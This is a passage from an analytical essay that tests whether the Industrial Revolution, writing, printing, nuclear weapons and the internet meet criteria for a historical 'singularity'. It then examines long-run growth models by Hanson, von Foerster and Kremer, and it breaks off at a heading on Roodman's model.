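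The change is easier to see over a lifetime, but how much a person saw depends on when they lived. Someone born in 1760 who died in 1831 saw output per head rise by less than a third. Someone born in 1790 who lived to 80 was born when growth was about 0.35% a year and died after half a century in which it averaged 1.25%. This is an acceleration within a human lifetime, as the stricter reading requires, but most of it came in the nineteenth century. The comparison also combines two sets of estimates. The United Kingdom then included Ireland, which was poorer, so the steep fall in Ireland's share of the population after the famine of the 1840s raised average output per head.

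The result is clearer for total output. British output grew by 0.60% a year between 1760 and 1780 and by 2.40% a year between 1831 and 1873, according to Crafts's estimates in Broadberry and Wallis (2025), *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*. The growth rate thus quadrupled in roughly a lifetime. Only about a sixth of that increase came from higher productivity, and the rest came from more workers, more capital and more education. So it matters whether a claim about the Industrial Revolution concerns the size of the economy or living standards.

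On the looser reading, the acceleration can take up to about 350 years, the doubling time of the English economy before 1700. It passes this test even if it began in the 1660s and was complete only in the mid-nineteenth century, because it would then have taken less than 200 years. If Crafts and Mills are right that there was no trend growth before the 1660s, the earlier doubling time was infinite, and an acceleration of any length would pass.

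Two hundred years is a short time on the scale of all history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output from 2000 BCE onwards and point to a sharp change of slope at the Industrial Revolution. The chart's logarithmic time axis can make even steady growth look curved, and estimates of world output before the nineteenth century are partly guesswork. Still, industrialised countries now grow at rates that would double income within a working life, and no society could have kept that up since 2000 BCE. Growth must have sped up greatly at some point, which is why Hanson counts industry as a separate growth mode.

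### Fewer bad years

Broadberry and Wallis looked at single years and found that "growth sped up" is a misleading summary. Average growth over a long period is the sum of two parts:

average growth = (share of growing years × average change in those years) + (share of shrinking years × average change in those years)

The second part is negative. For Britain, they give these figures for output per head:

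| Period | Share of years with growth | Average change in growing years | Average change in shrinking years | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1750 | 52% | +2.85% | −2.78% | 0.15% |
| 1750–1800 | 54% | +2.47% | −1.98% | 0.43% |

Growth in good years became slower after 1750. The long-run average nearly tripled because the bad years became much less bad.

The same pattern appears in richer data for 18 European and New World countries. Their average growth rose from 1.40% a year in 1820–1870 to 2.55% in 1950–2008, and about four-fifths of the improvement came from shrinking less. These economies shrank in about a third of years in the nineteenth century and about an eighth after 1950. The shrinking years between 1910 and 1950 were unusually severe. By this measure Shalizi's date of 1918 is too early, since the largest gains in stability came a generation later.

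Broadberry and Wallis conclude that faster technological progress cannot explain the change. If progress had added a fixed amount to every year's growth, good years should have improved along with bad ones. That argument assumes that the swings from year to year stayed the same size. The British figures also fit a rising trend combined with smaller swings. The higher trend would improve all years, while smaller swings would make good years less good and bad years less bad. The figures therefore don't rule out a role for technology, but they do show that an eighteenth-century Briton would have experienced the start of modern growth mainly as milder slumps.

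### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

The three leading economists of the period, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, all thought that growth had to end. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, sets out the reasoning they shared:

1. All production needs land as well as labour and capital. Food and wool come from the land, and so does the wood that heats iron furnaces.
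2. Labour and capital can increase, but the supply of land is fixed.
3. A growing economy therefore has to use poorer land, or work the same land harder, and gets less in return for each extra effort.
4. Wages and profits fall until growth stops.

Smith thought he could see this happening. He believed that interest rates fall as a country runs out of profitable investments. The English government could borrow at 3% in peacetime and the Dutch government at 2%, so he concluded that Holland was close to acquiring its "full complement of riches" and that England was not far behind. Malthus gave the best-known version of the problem in 1798, arguing that population tends to multiply while the food supply can at best grow by steady additions. At the time, his argument was ceasing to apply in the country where he published it.

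Smith's comparison with Holland was about the present, which suggests that they saw the end of growth as a forecast and not only as a distant theoretical limit. John Stuart Mill, the dominant economist of the mid-nineteenth century, was still troubled by the same limit after railways had crossed Britain.

Ordinary people didn't see the change either. Wrigley suggests that a man in the street in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution, but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through a more important one. According to *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter in another of Wrigley's books, the term "industrial revolution" came into common use only towards the end of the nineteenth century.

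This is strong but not conclusive evidence for the looser reading of unpredictability. Wrigley says people generally dismissed the possibility of such a transformation as idle optimism, which suggests that somebody had raised it. A few optimists may have been right in outline, though none of the three economists best placed to judge agreed with them.

Their mistake was partly conceptual. They were right that an economy which gets its energy from plants cannot grow for long. According to Wrigley's lecture, the sunlight that falls on the United Kingdom each year carries as much energy as 22 billion tons of coal, but plants could capture the equivalent of only about 40 million tons at best. Much of that is then lost to other animals and along the food chain. Coal removed this limit because it is the stored plant growth of millions of years. By the early nineteenth century British miners were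 digging up more than 20 million tons a year, and in 1913 they dug up 287 million.

Smith and Ricardo knew about coal, but they had no way to count firewood, oats for horses and coal as amounts of the same thing, energy. They therefore could not see that coal had broken the link between production and land. Physicists worked out the concept of energy only in the nineteenth century.

A concept that people lack is different from one they cannot grasp. Wrigley points out that heirs to English estates already understood stored growth, because they could sell oaks their great-grandfathers had planted and spend a century's growth at once. If someone had explained to Smith that a coal seam is like a very old wood, he would probably have understood and seen what it meant for Holland. Most of what came later could probably have been explained to him too, so the Industrial Revolution fails the stricter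 reading.

### Earlier booms that ended

The economists' pessimism was reasonable because earlier booms had ended. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, calls such booms "efflorescences", or flowerings. During them, population and living standards both rise for a sustained period, towns grow and technology improves. His examples include medieval Europe, Qing China and the Dutch Republic in its Golden Age.

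The Dutch case is the closest to Britain's. About 25% of the Dutch lived in towns of 5,000 or more people in 1600, and 34% in 1700. By the 1670s only about 40% of Dutch workers were in farming, a share England reached more than a century later. Productivity in Holland, measured as output for a given amount of labour, capital and education, rose by 0.64% a year between 1540 and 1620. Broadberry and Wallis note that Britain never matched this rate in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. Dutch productivity then fell sharply until 1665 and barely grew afterwards. By 1800 the share of people in towns had fallen back below 30%.

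China had some of the necessary technology much earlier. Ironmakers in Northern Song China widely used coke, a fuel made from coal, some 700 years before Abraham Darby rediscovered the method in England. An observer who saw only the invention could have wrongly predicted an industrial revolution in the eleventh century.

In 1760, Britain might have looked like another efflorescence, a period of growth that would eventually fade. Wrigley's main argument is that Britain's growth was remarkable for the "absence of any deceleration" rather than for a sudden acceleration. By the early nineteenth century, the English population was growing by about 1.7% a year, enough to double in just over 40 years. In earlier centuries such growth would have pushed living standards down, but this time output per head kept rising slowly.

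The fading of earlier booms shows that an acceleration can be temporary, but it is weaker evidence about whether the changes can be reversed. When the Dutch economy stopped growing, the Dutch remained among the richest people in Europe and did not return to the life of their medieval ancestors. If growth ended everywhere tomorrow, people would still have electricity and railways.

### Why growth lasted this time

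Wrigley attributes sustained growth to coal. The Dutch also burned a stored fuel, peat, but peat represents thousands of years of plant growth, while coal represents millions. This explains why an economy like the Dutch one could keep growing if it burned coal, but it cannot be the full explanation, because Song China had coal and knew how to smelt iron with it.

Mokyr adds an explanation based on useful knowledge, which he divides into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, such as a recipe, and propositional knowledge is knowledge of why it works. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this explanation. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a model of how new products drive out old ones.

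Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen knew many techniques but rarely knew why they worked. They could therefore improve them only by trial and error, and an inventor might waste years on alchemy or a perpetual motion machine. Natural philosophers, meanwhile, developed theories with little contact with workshops. The scientific habits of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, such as precise measurement and repeatable experiments, brought theory and craft together. Insights into atmospheric pressure helped inventors improve the steam engine, and steelmaking improved once people understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. The new machines in turn gave scientists new questions they could answer. Each invention therefore made the next one easier, whereas earlier inventions had often led nowhere.

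Mokyr adds two conditions. Britain had many skilled artisans and engineers who could build what others designed, and its Parliament let groups that stood to lose from change bargain over it but gave them less power to block it.

Some of the most famous inventions owed nothing to science, which is a problem for this account. Econlib's biography of Mokyr gives the example of James Hargreaves, a tinkerer who built the spinning jenny through small mechanical improvements. Broadberry and Wallis cite a view that such machines were so simple that people were almost bound to invent them once they looked. Slow productivity growth up to 1873 also suggests that science contributed little at first. This evidence weakens Mokyr's account as an explanation of how the Industrial Revolution began, but does little to weaken it as an explanation of why the revolution continued after the simple inventions had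 run out.

If growth depends on institutions and habits, it can stop. The Nobel Prize background paper warns that threats such as dominant companies and restrictions on academic freedom could bring back stagnation. John Hassler, who chaired the prize committee, said in the Nobel Prize press release (2025) that economic growth "cannot be taken for granted". Mokyr, however, quoted by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, calls the Industrial Revolution a phase transition that has "unalterably changed" how the economy works. His work explains why growth has lasted for two centuries, but it doesn't guarantee that growth will continue.

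### When Britain could no longer go back

On the stricter reading, whether the Industrial Revolution was irreversible depends on what would happen if people gave up coal, machines and their successors. Wrigley cites a rule of thumb that burning one ton of coal a year saves one hectare of woodland. Replacing the 20 million tons that Britain mined annually in the early nineteenth century would have taken about 20 million hectares of woodland, roughly the area of Great Britain, leaving no room for fields.

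That shows Britain could not have kept its industry without coal, but not that Britons would have died in large numbers. Around 1800 their farms still met some 90% of the country's food needs, and people and animals supplied most of the power for farm work. Giving up coal would have meant cold houses, ruined industries and surely deaths, though perhaps not a collapse. As with farming, the early adopters probably had the option of going back, which their descendants lost.

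Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that eliminating electricity today would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life, because health care and trade now depend on it. Wrigley's account makes recovery from a collapse look harder than Vinge expected. If cheap coal allowed growth to continue the first time, the lack of easily reached fossil fuels, which Vinge treated as an exception, would be a serious obstacle.

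Wrigley compares the Industrial Revolution to Pandora's jar because it released powers to produce and to destroy that people cannot put back. He thinks it is still uncertain whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

### Verdict

| Criterion | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Met: earlier booms faded, but humanity has not gone back to an economy without fossil fuels and machines | Met today; doubtful for Britain around 1800, which could still largely feed itself without coal |
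| Sudden acceleration | Met: British growth sped up over less than 200 years, against an earlier doubling time of about 350 | Met for Britain's total output; probably met for output per head, but mainly in the nineteenth century rather than in the decades after 1760 |
| Unpredictability | Largely met: the leading economists of the time expected growth to end, though a few optimists may have guessed better | Not met: contemporaries lacked the concept of energy, but someone could have explained it to them |

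## Writing, printing, nuclear weapons and the internet

Of fire, farming and industry, only industry comes close to meeting all three criteria when they are read loosely. If every important invention met the criteria, they would not distinguish singularities from other important inventions. Writing, printing, nuclear weapons and the internet are good test cases because people often call them revolutionary but seldom call them singularities, although Kelly did call writing a singularity of a sort.

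### Writing as bookkeeping

*The Evolution of Writing* (2014) traces the first script, in Mesopotamia, to small clay tokens that people used from about 8000 BC to keep count of goods. A cone stood for a small measure of grain, for example, and an egg-shaped token for a jar of oil. Tokens turned into writing in several steps:

1. Around 3500 BC, accountants sealed tokens, probably recording a debt, inside a hollow clay ball. Some pressed the tokens into the outside of the ball first, so that anyone could check the contents without breaking it.
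2. By about 3200 BC, the marks had made the tokens unnecessary, and solid clay tablets replaced the balls.
3. About 3100 BC, scribes began to draw the goods with a stylus and to write the number separately. They could now record 33 jars of oil with seven signs instead of 33.
4. About 3000 BC, they needed to record people's names as well. They did this with pictures of things that sounded similar, and so signs came to stand for sounds.

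The earliest texts not about goods are names in the royal tombs at Ur, from about 2700 to 2600 BC. It therefore took some 5,000 years to get from tokens to signs for sounds, and a few more centuries for writing to be used for more than accounts. The date of writing's invention depends on what counts as writing, since *When is non-writing writing?* argues that the earliest signs in both Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica did not yet record a particular language.

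A slow start doesn't rule out sudden acceleration on the looser reading, but the claim would require evidence that population or output then grew faster. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia alongside states, so its effect on growth would be hard to separate from that of states.

Writing probably meets the looser reading of unpredictability, because an accountant pressing a cone into wet clay had no reason to expect that such marks would lead to literature. Later inventors of writing could not easily have learned from him either. *When is non-writing writing?* lists three places where writing was certainly invented from nothing, which are Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. The scholar Silvia Ferrara counts four or five, adding Egypt and perhaps Easter Island, according to a review quoted in Language Log's *The invention, development, and decipherment of writing*. However, nobody has proved that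 the major scripts are unrelated, according to the same post.

Writing does not qualify under the stricter interpretation, because people who used tokens already knew that an object could stand for something else and could have learned to read.

### Scripts that died out

The Greeks are the best-known case of a people losing writing. Mycenaean Greeks kept palace accounts in a script called Linear B until the palaces fell around 1200 BC. *The Recovery of Literacy* gives the standard view that the Greeks then forgot the script. They left no more inscriptions until they scratched alphabetic graffiti on pots, in 750 BC at the earliest.

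Waal (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, disputes this. She argues that the Greeks adopted the alphabet in or before the eleventh century BC, but wrote mainly on palm leaves and other materials that have since perished. She notes that the Phoenicians, the supposed source of the Greek letters, settled on writing from right to left during the eleventh century, while early Greek inscriptions run in either direction, as older Semitic ones do. If the Greeks had borrowed the alphabet around 800 BC, they would probably have borrowed the fixed direction too. The early Greek inscriptions also use 33 local versions of the alphabet, which suggests that it had been changing from place to place for a long time.

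These arguments make an earlier alphabet plausible, but they are indirect, since nobody has found a definite Greek alphabetic inscription from before the eighth century BC. Waal's best reply is Cyprus, where no texts survive from about 950 BC to the eighth century. The later Cypriot script continues the earlier one, so people must have kept writing in between.

Houston, Baines and Cooper (2003), in *Last Writing*, report an even longer gap in the Indus region, which had no script for more than 1,650 years after about 1900 BC, though texts on perishable materials may have been lost there too. They examine three reasons why a script might die out: it loses prestige, people use it for only a few purposes, or too few people can read and write to train the next generation. If Linear B served only the palaces, the second reason would explain why it disappeared with them.

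Writing meets the looser reading of irreversibility even if both regions lost it, because people elsewhere kept writing. On the stricter reading, whether it qualifies depends on the date. If the standard view is right, Greeks lived without writing for about four centuries. Many settlements disappeared in that period, but the collapse of the palaces came first and led to the loss of writing. Today, hospitals, food supply chains and governments depend on written records, so giving up writing would probably be deadly.

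### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds, according to Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Economists studying whole economies had found no effect of printing on productivity or income per head. Dittmar compared cities instead, and found that those with presses before 1500 grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

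Dittmar tested whether printers had chosen cities that were about to boom. He looked at growth between 1400 and 1500 and found that the printing cities had no significant advantage before they got their presses. He also used their distance from Mainz. At first only a few men there knew how to print, and printers carried the craft outwards, so cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier. Distance from Mainz was not associated with city growth before printing, so if nearer cities grew faster afterwards, the likely reason is that they had presses.

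In one of Dittmar's regressions, an early press made a city about 21% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been (0.19 on a logarithmic scale), a smaller effect than "60% faster" may suggest. He estimates that printing accounted for 18% of city growth in that century. Ports gained most, probably because their merchants could use printed manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping.

Cities can also grow without the economy growing. More people died than were born in the cities of this period, so they grew by attracting migrants, and part of their growth came at the expense of other places. Crafts and Mills found no trend growth in English output per person before the 1660s, two centuries after Gutenberg. Printing made particular cities grow faster, but nobody has shown that it sped up economic growth overall.

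Printing meets the looser reading of irreversibility, since humanity as a whole never went back to copying books by hand. It probably fails the stricter reading in every period, because a sixteenth-century town could have returned to handwritten books without anyone starving, and people today could replace most printed matter with screens.

Some effects of printing were unpredictable. An early printer could foresee cheaper books but hardly the religious wars of the next two centuries. Dittmar notes that print was critical to the spread of the Reformation, and suggests that the conflicts that followed may have offset some of the economic benefits of printing in Germany and the Netherlands, where printing cities grew relatively slowly. Printing clearly does not meet the stricter reading of unpredictability, since people in 1440 already had books and could have understood a world with many more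 of them.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons arrived much more abruptly than writing or printing. The first test took place in July 1945, and within a month two more bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Whether nuclear weapons count as a sudden acceleration depends on the measure. The destructive power of a single bomb rose almost at once. But if we chose a measure to suit each invention, nearly all would meet the criterion. Printing, for instance, would meet it if we counted books. If the measure is population or economic output, nuclear weapons don't meet it, because a warhead doesn't produce anything.

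Rich countries grew unusually fast after 1950, and the bomb may have helped by deterring major wars. That would fit Broadberry and Wallis's finding that most of the improvement in growth came from fewer and milder bad years. But many other things changed in those decades, and it is hard to know how many wars there would have been without the bomb.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that competition makes irreversible even though people don't depend on it to survive. A government can dismantle its warheads, as South Africa did, but it can't make everyone forget how to build them, and a state that disarms alone may fear those that don't. Nuclear weapons are therefore irreversible on the looser reading. But they aren't on the stricter one, because nobody would starve if all states disarmed on the same day. Disarmament might lead to a great war that killed millions, but this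 is a guess about politics, whereas a city without farms would certainly go hungry.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, also calls nuclear risks irreversible, but he means that a single failure may do damage nobody can repair. That would be true of a nuclear war even if people could uninvent the bomb.

The people who built the atomic bomb intended to produce an enormous explosion, so they foresaw its most important effect. The decades of deterrence that followed were harder to foresee. Nuclear weapons therefore only partly meet the looser reading of unpredictability. They do not meet the stricter one, because anyone who had seen a city burn could understand what the new weapon did.

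### The internet

The internet spread quickly. According to Makrehchi, about half of the world's population was online by 2018, after some 25 years. Personal computers had reached only about 10% by the mid-1990s, after nearly two decades.

As with the use of fire, however, a habit can spread without growth speeding up. Dittmar notes that economists found no productivity gains from computers until the mid-1990s. American productivity growth then picked up but slowed again about a decade later. Like the temporary booms of foragers and early farmers, this speedup was too short to count as a lasting acceleration.

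The internet meets the looser reading of irreversibility because humanity has not given it up. The stricter reading is harder to judge. In 1995 most people could have lost the internet without noticing. Today, payments, deliveries and hospitals rely on it, and a permanent shutdown would do great harm, though it might not cause mass death if people could still use telephones and paper.

Some forecasts from before the internet were wrong. One commenter on Language Log recalls a journalism teacher who said in the early 1970s that writing would soon be passé, and another points out that smartphones brought the written word back. But one teacher's bad guess doesn't show that nobody guessed better, and the engineers who linked computers together meant people to share information through them. It is therefore doubtful that the internet meets the looser reading. It clearly fails the stricter one,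 because many people who grew up without it now use it every day.

### Governability as a fourth criterion

Makrehchi reaches a more sweeping conclusion, that "history offers no examples of true singularities". He lists the seven events that he thinks come closest, with a reason why each falls short:

| Event | Why it falls short, according to Makrehchi |
|---|---|
| Writing, from about 3200 BCE | It spread slowly, over centuries |
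| The Black Death, 1347–1351 | It did not permanently change systems of government |
| Printing, from the 1450s | Its spread and regulation took decades |
| The Columbian Exchange, after 1492 | States and markets absorbed it as they evolved |
| The Industrial Revolution | It came in waves, within political and resource limits |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties |
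| The internet, 1990s–2000s | Economics, law and human attention constrained it |

The list omits fire and farming, and two of its entries, a plague and an exchange of crops, animals and diseases between continents, are not technologies. Makrehchi calls such events "phase transitions", meaning rapid shifts that people could still govern. Writing does not fit that definition, because he describes it as spreading slowly.

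He rules out some of these changes because they were slow, but his general argument is that new norms and institutions eventually brought all of them under control. This in effect adds a fourth criterion for a singularity, that people must lose the ability to govern what is happening. He also uses governability as one of five tests for AI.

Whether farming passes the fourth test, ungovernability, depends on how we read the word "eventually". The first farmers had no states, and nobody could have stopped farming from spreading across a continent. States, tax collectors and written laws came thousands of years later. Farming passes the test for most of its early history if we count only the institutions that existed at the time, but fails if we also count later ones.

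Industry is easier to exclude because institutions gave people some control over it. Mokyr argues that Britain's Parliament let the losers from industrial change bargain over it, and Makrehchi points to nineteenth-century reforms of labour law and markets. But more than two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began, people still haven't controlled carbon emissions from fossil fuels. Shalizi would also object to counting institutions as evidence of control, since he treats markets and bureaucracies as part of the singularity.

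Because Makrehchi's criterion has no time limit, it is also biased towards finding that people regained control. Historians can only write about transitions that somebody survived, and survivors usually build institutions of some kind. The criterion therefore almost rules out past events in advance, much like definitions that require a singularity to be unique or still to come. A time limit, such as a lifetime, would make it more useful.

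### Verdict

| Case | Irreversibility | Sudden acceleration | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Looser: met, even if Greece and the Indus region lost it. Stricter: probably met today, but not in the Bronze Age | Not shown on either reading | Looser: probably met. Stricter: not met |
| Printing | Looser: met. Stricter: probably not met | Not shown on either reading, though cities with early presses grew faster | Looser: met for its religious and political effects. Stricter: not met |
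| Nuclear weapons | Looser: met, through competition. Stricter: not met | Not met for population or output on either reading, although the weapons themselves came suddenly | Looser: partly met. Stricter: not met |
| The internet | Looser: met. Stricter: doubtful today, not met in the 1990s | Not shown on either reading, since productivity rose only for a time | Looser: doubtful. Stricter: not met |

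Sudden acceleration is the most useful of the three criteria for ruling cases out. Writing, printing, nuclear weapons and the internet don't meet it on either reading, while the Industrial Revolution does. The looser reading of irreversibility excludes none of the four. The stricter reading of unpredictability excludes them all, but it also excludes farming and industry, so it can't separate the usual examples of singularities from other major inventions.

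Writing and printing were both irreversible and unpredictable on the looser readings of those terms, but nobody has shown that either made population or output grow faster. They would count as singularities if two of the three criteria were enough. Requiring all three excludes them, but it also makes farming a doubtful case, because nobody has shown that it sped up growth either.

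## The long record of population and economic growth

The effect of one technology is hard to find in growth figures because population and output respond to many things at once. The whole record of human growth can instead be treated as one case. Growth may have run at a steady rate for very long periods and jumped a few times to a much higher one, or it may have sped up all along on a single hyperbolic curve. We can ask how sudden the acceleration was only if growth jumped, because continuous acceleration doesn't happen at a particular date.

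### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson argues for jumps. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides the human past into three growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly steady rate:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Length of the change-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | a few millennia |
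| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | a few centuries |

The figure for foraging assumes steady growth from some 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people over roughly two million years. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings, each taking nearly a quarter of a million years.

Both transitions took much less time than the economy had previously taken to double, so they meet the looser reading of sudden acceleration. Worldwide, though, both took longer than a human lifetime. Hanson calls both singularities. He excludes fire, writing and computers because he thinks most innovations happen within a growth mode and leave its growth rate unchanged.

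The modes come from an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Its simplest model adds several exponential terms. A fast-growing term can have little effect for a long time because it starts out tiny. Once it overtakes the slower terms, the whole economy grows at its rate.

The sum needed four terms to fit well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no known way of life. Hanson concluded that it was there only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. He therefore tried another way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

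C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A very large a gives an instant switch to the faster mode, and an a near zero gives a very slow one. With three modes, the best fit had an a of 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming replaced foraging, since both needed the same land, while industry and farming helped each other grow.

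The average error was 1.8% for the four-term sum and 1.7% for the three-mode version, against 10% for the best hyperbola. This gap is weaker evidence for Hanson's models than it looks, because each has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has only two or three. A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better whether or not it is true. An error below 2% is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of how many people lived 10,000 years ago.

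### The next mode

Another jump of the same kind would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, cutting a doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's article gives a range of "from a week to a month", which is too short for a 15-year starting point.

The shorter figure resembles the results of Hanson's three-mode version, where the industrial economy is still in the middle of a slow transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years. From that rate, he calculated that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next mode. But a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11% a year, and the 2008 article itself describes world growth from 1950 to 2003 as relatively steady, with little sign of acceleration.

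His forecasts have moved a good deal:

- In June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected a doubling time between one month and four years.
- Hanson (2000), in a later version of the main paper, wrote that the doubling time might be a matter of days.
- Another version, quoted by Econlib, gives 7 to 16 days and calls the prediction "remarkably precise".

The longest of these doubling times is about 200 times the shortest. All are based on the same history, so their precision comes from the choice of model.

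The date of the next jump in growth depends on how long each growth mode lasts. By the 2008 count, the economy doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so the next jump seems overdue. Hanson gets a date of about 2075 by comparing industry with the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times. If the jump were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution was for its time, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, which would meet the stricter reading of sudden acceleration.

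One can test the method by imagining someone in the farming era who knew only about the change from foraging. They would have expected a second 250-fold speed-up to cut the 900-year doubling time to 3.6 years, which is off by a factor of about four but still roughly right. Their timing would have been much worse, because nine farming-era doublings, counted from about 4900 BC, would have put the next jump around AD 3200.

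Hanson tested his models using data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold increase in output over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred three-mode version predicted only 22-fold. He concluded that his estimates of growth rates are more reliable than his estimates of dates. Even so, he has only two past jumps to learn from, or three if the growth of brains counts as a mode.

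### The doomsday formula

The best-known argument that population growth follows a single curve is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted one formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, predicted that the world would end on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans might be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions against nature, and a bigger coalition is better at keeping its members alive. In that case the growth rate rises with the population N:

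growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants. The data gave a k of 0.990, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and the solution is a hyperbola:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

For 2020, the bracket is 6.87, which raised to the power 0.99 is 6.74. Dividing 179 billion by 6.74 gives about 27 billion people. The growth rate at any date is 0.99 divided by the years remaining.

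| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Growth rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% a year |

The formula missed the 24 estimates by about 7% on average. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards for fun and found that it put a population of one 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so they did not think it held for all time.

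The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The forecast has a stated margin of error of 5.5 years either way, but it is wrong even with that margin. The world has just over 8 billion people, while the formula gives more than 200 billion for the start of 2026.

### When and why it failed

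The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the real population slightly above the formula's prediction as late as 1994.

The forecast failed because population growth stopped accelerating within a few years of the article. According to Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, growth reached its fastest rate in the early 1960s. Population totals still stayed close to the forecast for decades because the formula's growth rate was modest at first. It implied growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, while actual growth averaged about 1.8% over the next forty years.

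Population growth stopped accelerating for two main reasons. First, the acceleration of recent centuries came mostly from fewer deaths, especially of children, as the demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press agency APA (News.at, *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*). Once most children survive, further falls in mortality add little to growth. Second, only more births could then have raised the growth rate, and births have a biological limit. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so even if each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population could not grow by more than roughly 25% a year. The growth rate predicted by the formula passed that limit at the end of 2022.

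The global birth rate has instead fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The criticism is true of the formula but a little unfair to the article, which ends with a proposal to cut the birth rate by about half, using a "peoplo-stat" that would regulate population as a thermostat regulates temperature.

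In an anniversary comment in *Science*, summarized by News.at, the economist Javier Birchenall says he thinks the mistake in von Foerster's article was to treat a passing demographic change as a timeless law. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, answers that the article was tongue-in-cheek and that its real subject was how a population might be kept within bounds. They are arguing about different things. Rocha is probably right about what von Foerster believed, but Birchenall's warning still applies to anyone who extends a hyperbolic curve into the future and believes the result.

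### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's coalitions were a suggestion rather than an economic theory. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a theory in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. Output Y depends on technology A and population p, with a fixed amount of land: Y = A × p^α, where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. Extra people add less and less, because they share the same land.
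2. In a poor society, population grows until output per person is down to subsistence, y. Setting Y/p equal to y gives p = (A/y)^(1/(1−α)), so better technology means more people rather than richer ones.
3. Everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and anyone can copy it. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population: (dA/dt)/A = g × p, where g is a constant.
4. Putting the second and third steps together gives (dp/dt)/p = g × p/(1−α).

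The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's result with k = 1. If α is one half, technology that improves by 0.1% a year lets population grow by 0.2% a year.

Kremer's data went back a million years. DeLong (1998) reproduces his population figures, from which one can calculate the growth rates:

| Period | Population at start and end | Average growth per year |
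|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 125,000 to 4 million | 0.0004% |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million to 50 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million to 170 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million to 265 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million to 425 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million to 720 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 0.51% |
| 1850–1950 | 1.2 billion to 2.5 billion | 0.73% |

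Over the whole table, bigger populations grew faster, as Kremer's theory predicts. But in the first millennium AD there were more people than ever before, and the population growth rate fell by about two-thirds. A supporter can reasonably blame plagues and fallen empires, but then the theory describes a tendency that can fail for a thousand years.

The second step stopped holding once people became rich. Hanson notes that in the last century or so wealth has grown faster than population seems "able or willing to". New ideas now make people richer without increasing their number. This explains why the population formula stopped working, but it leaves open whether ideas still speed up economic growth, so later work mostly uses output instead of population.

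### Roodman's model

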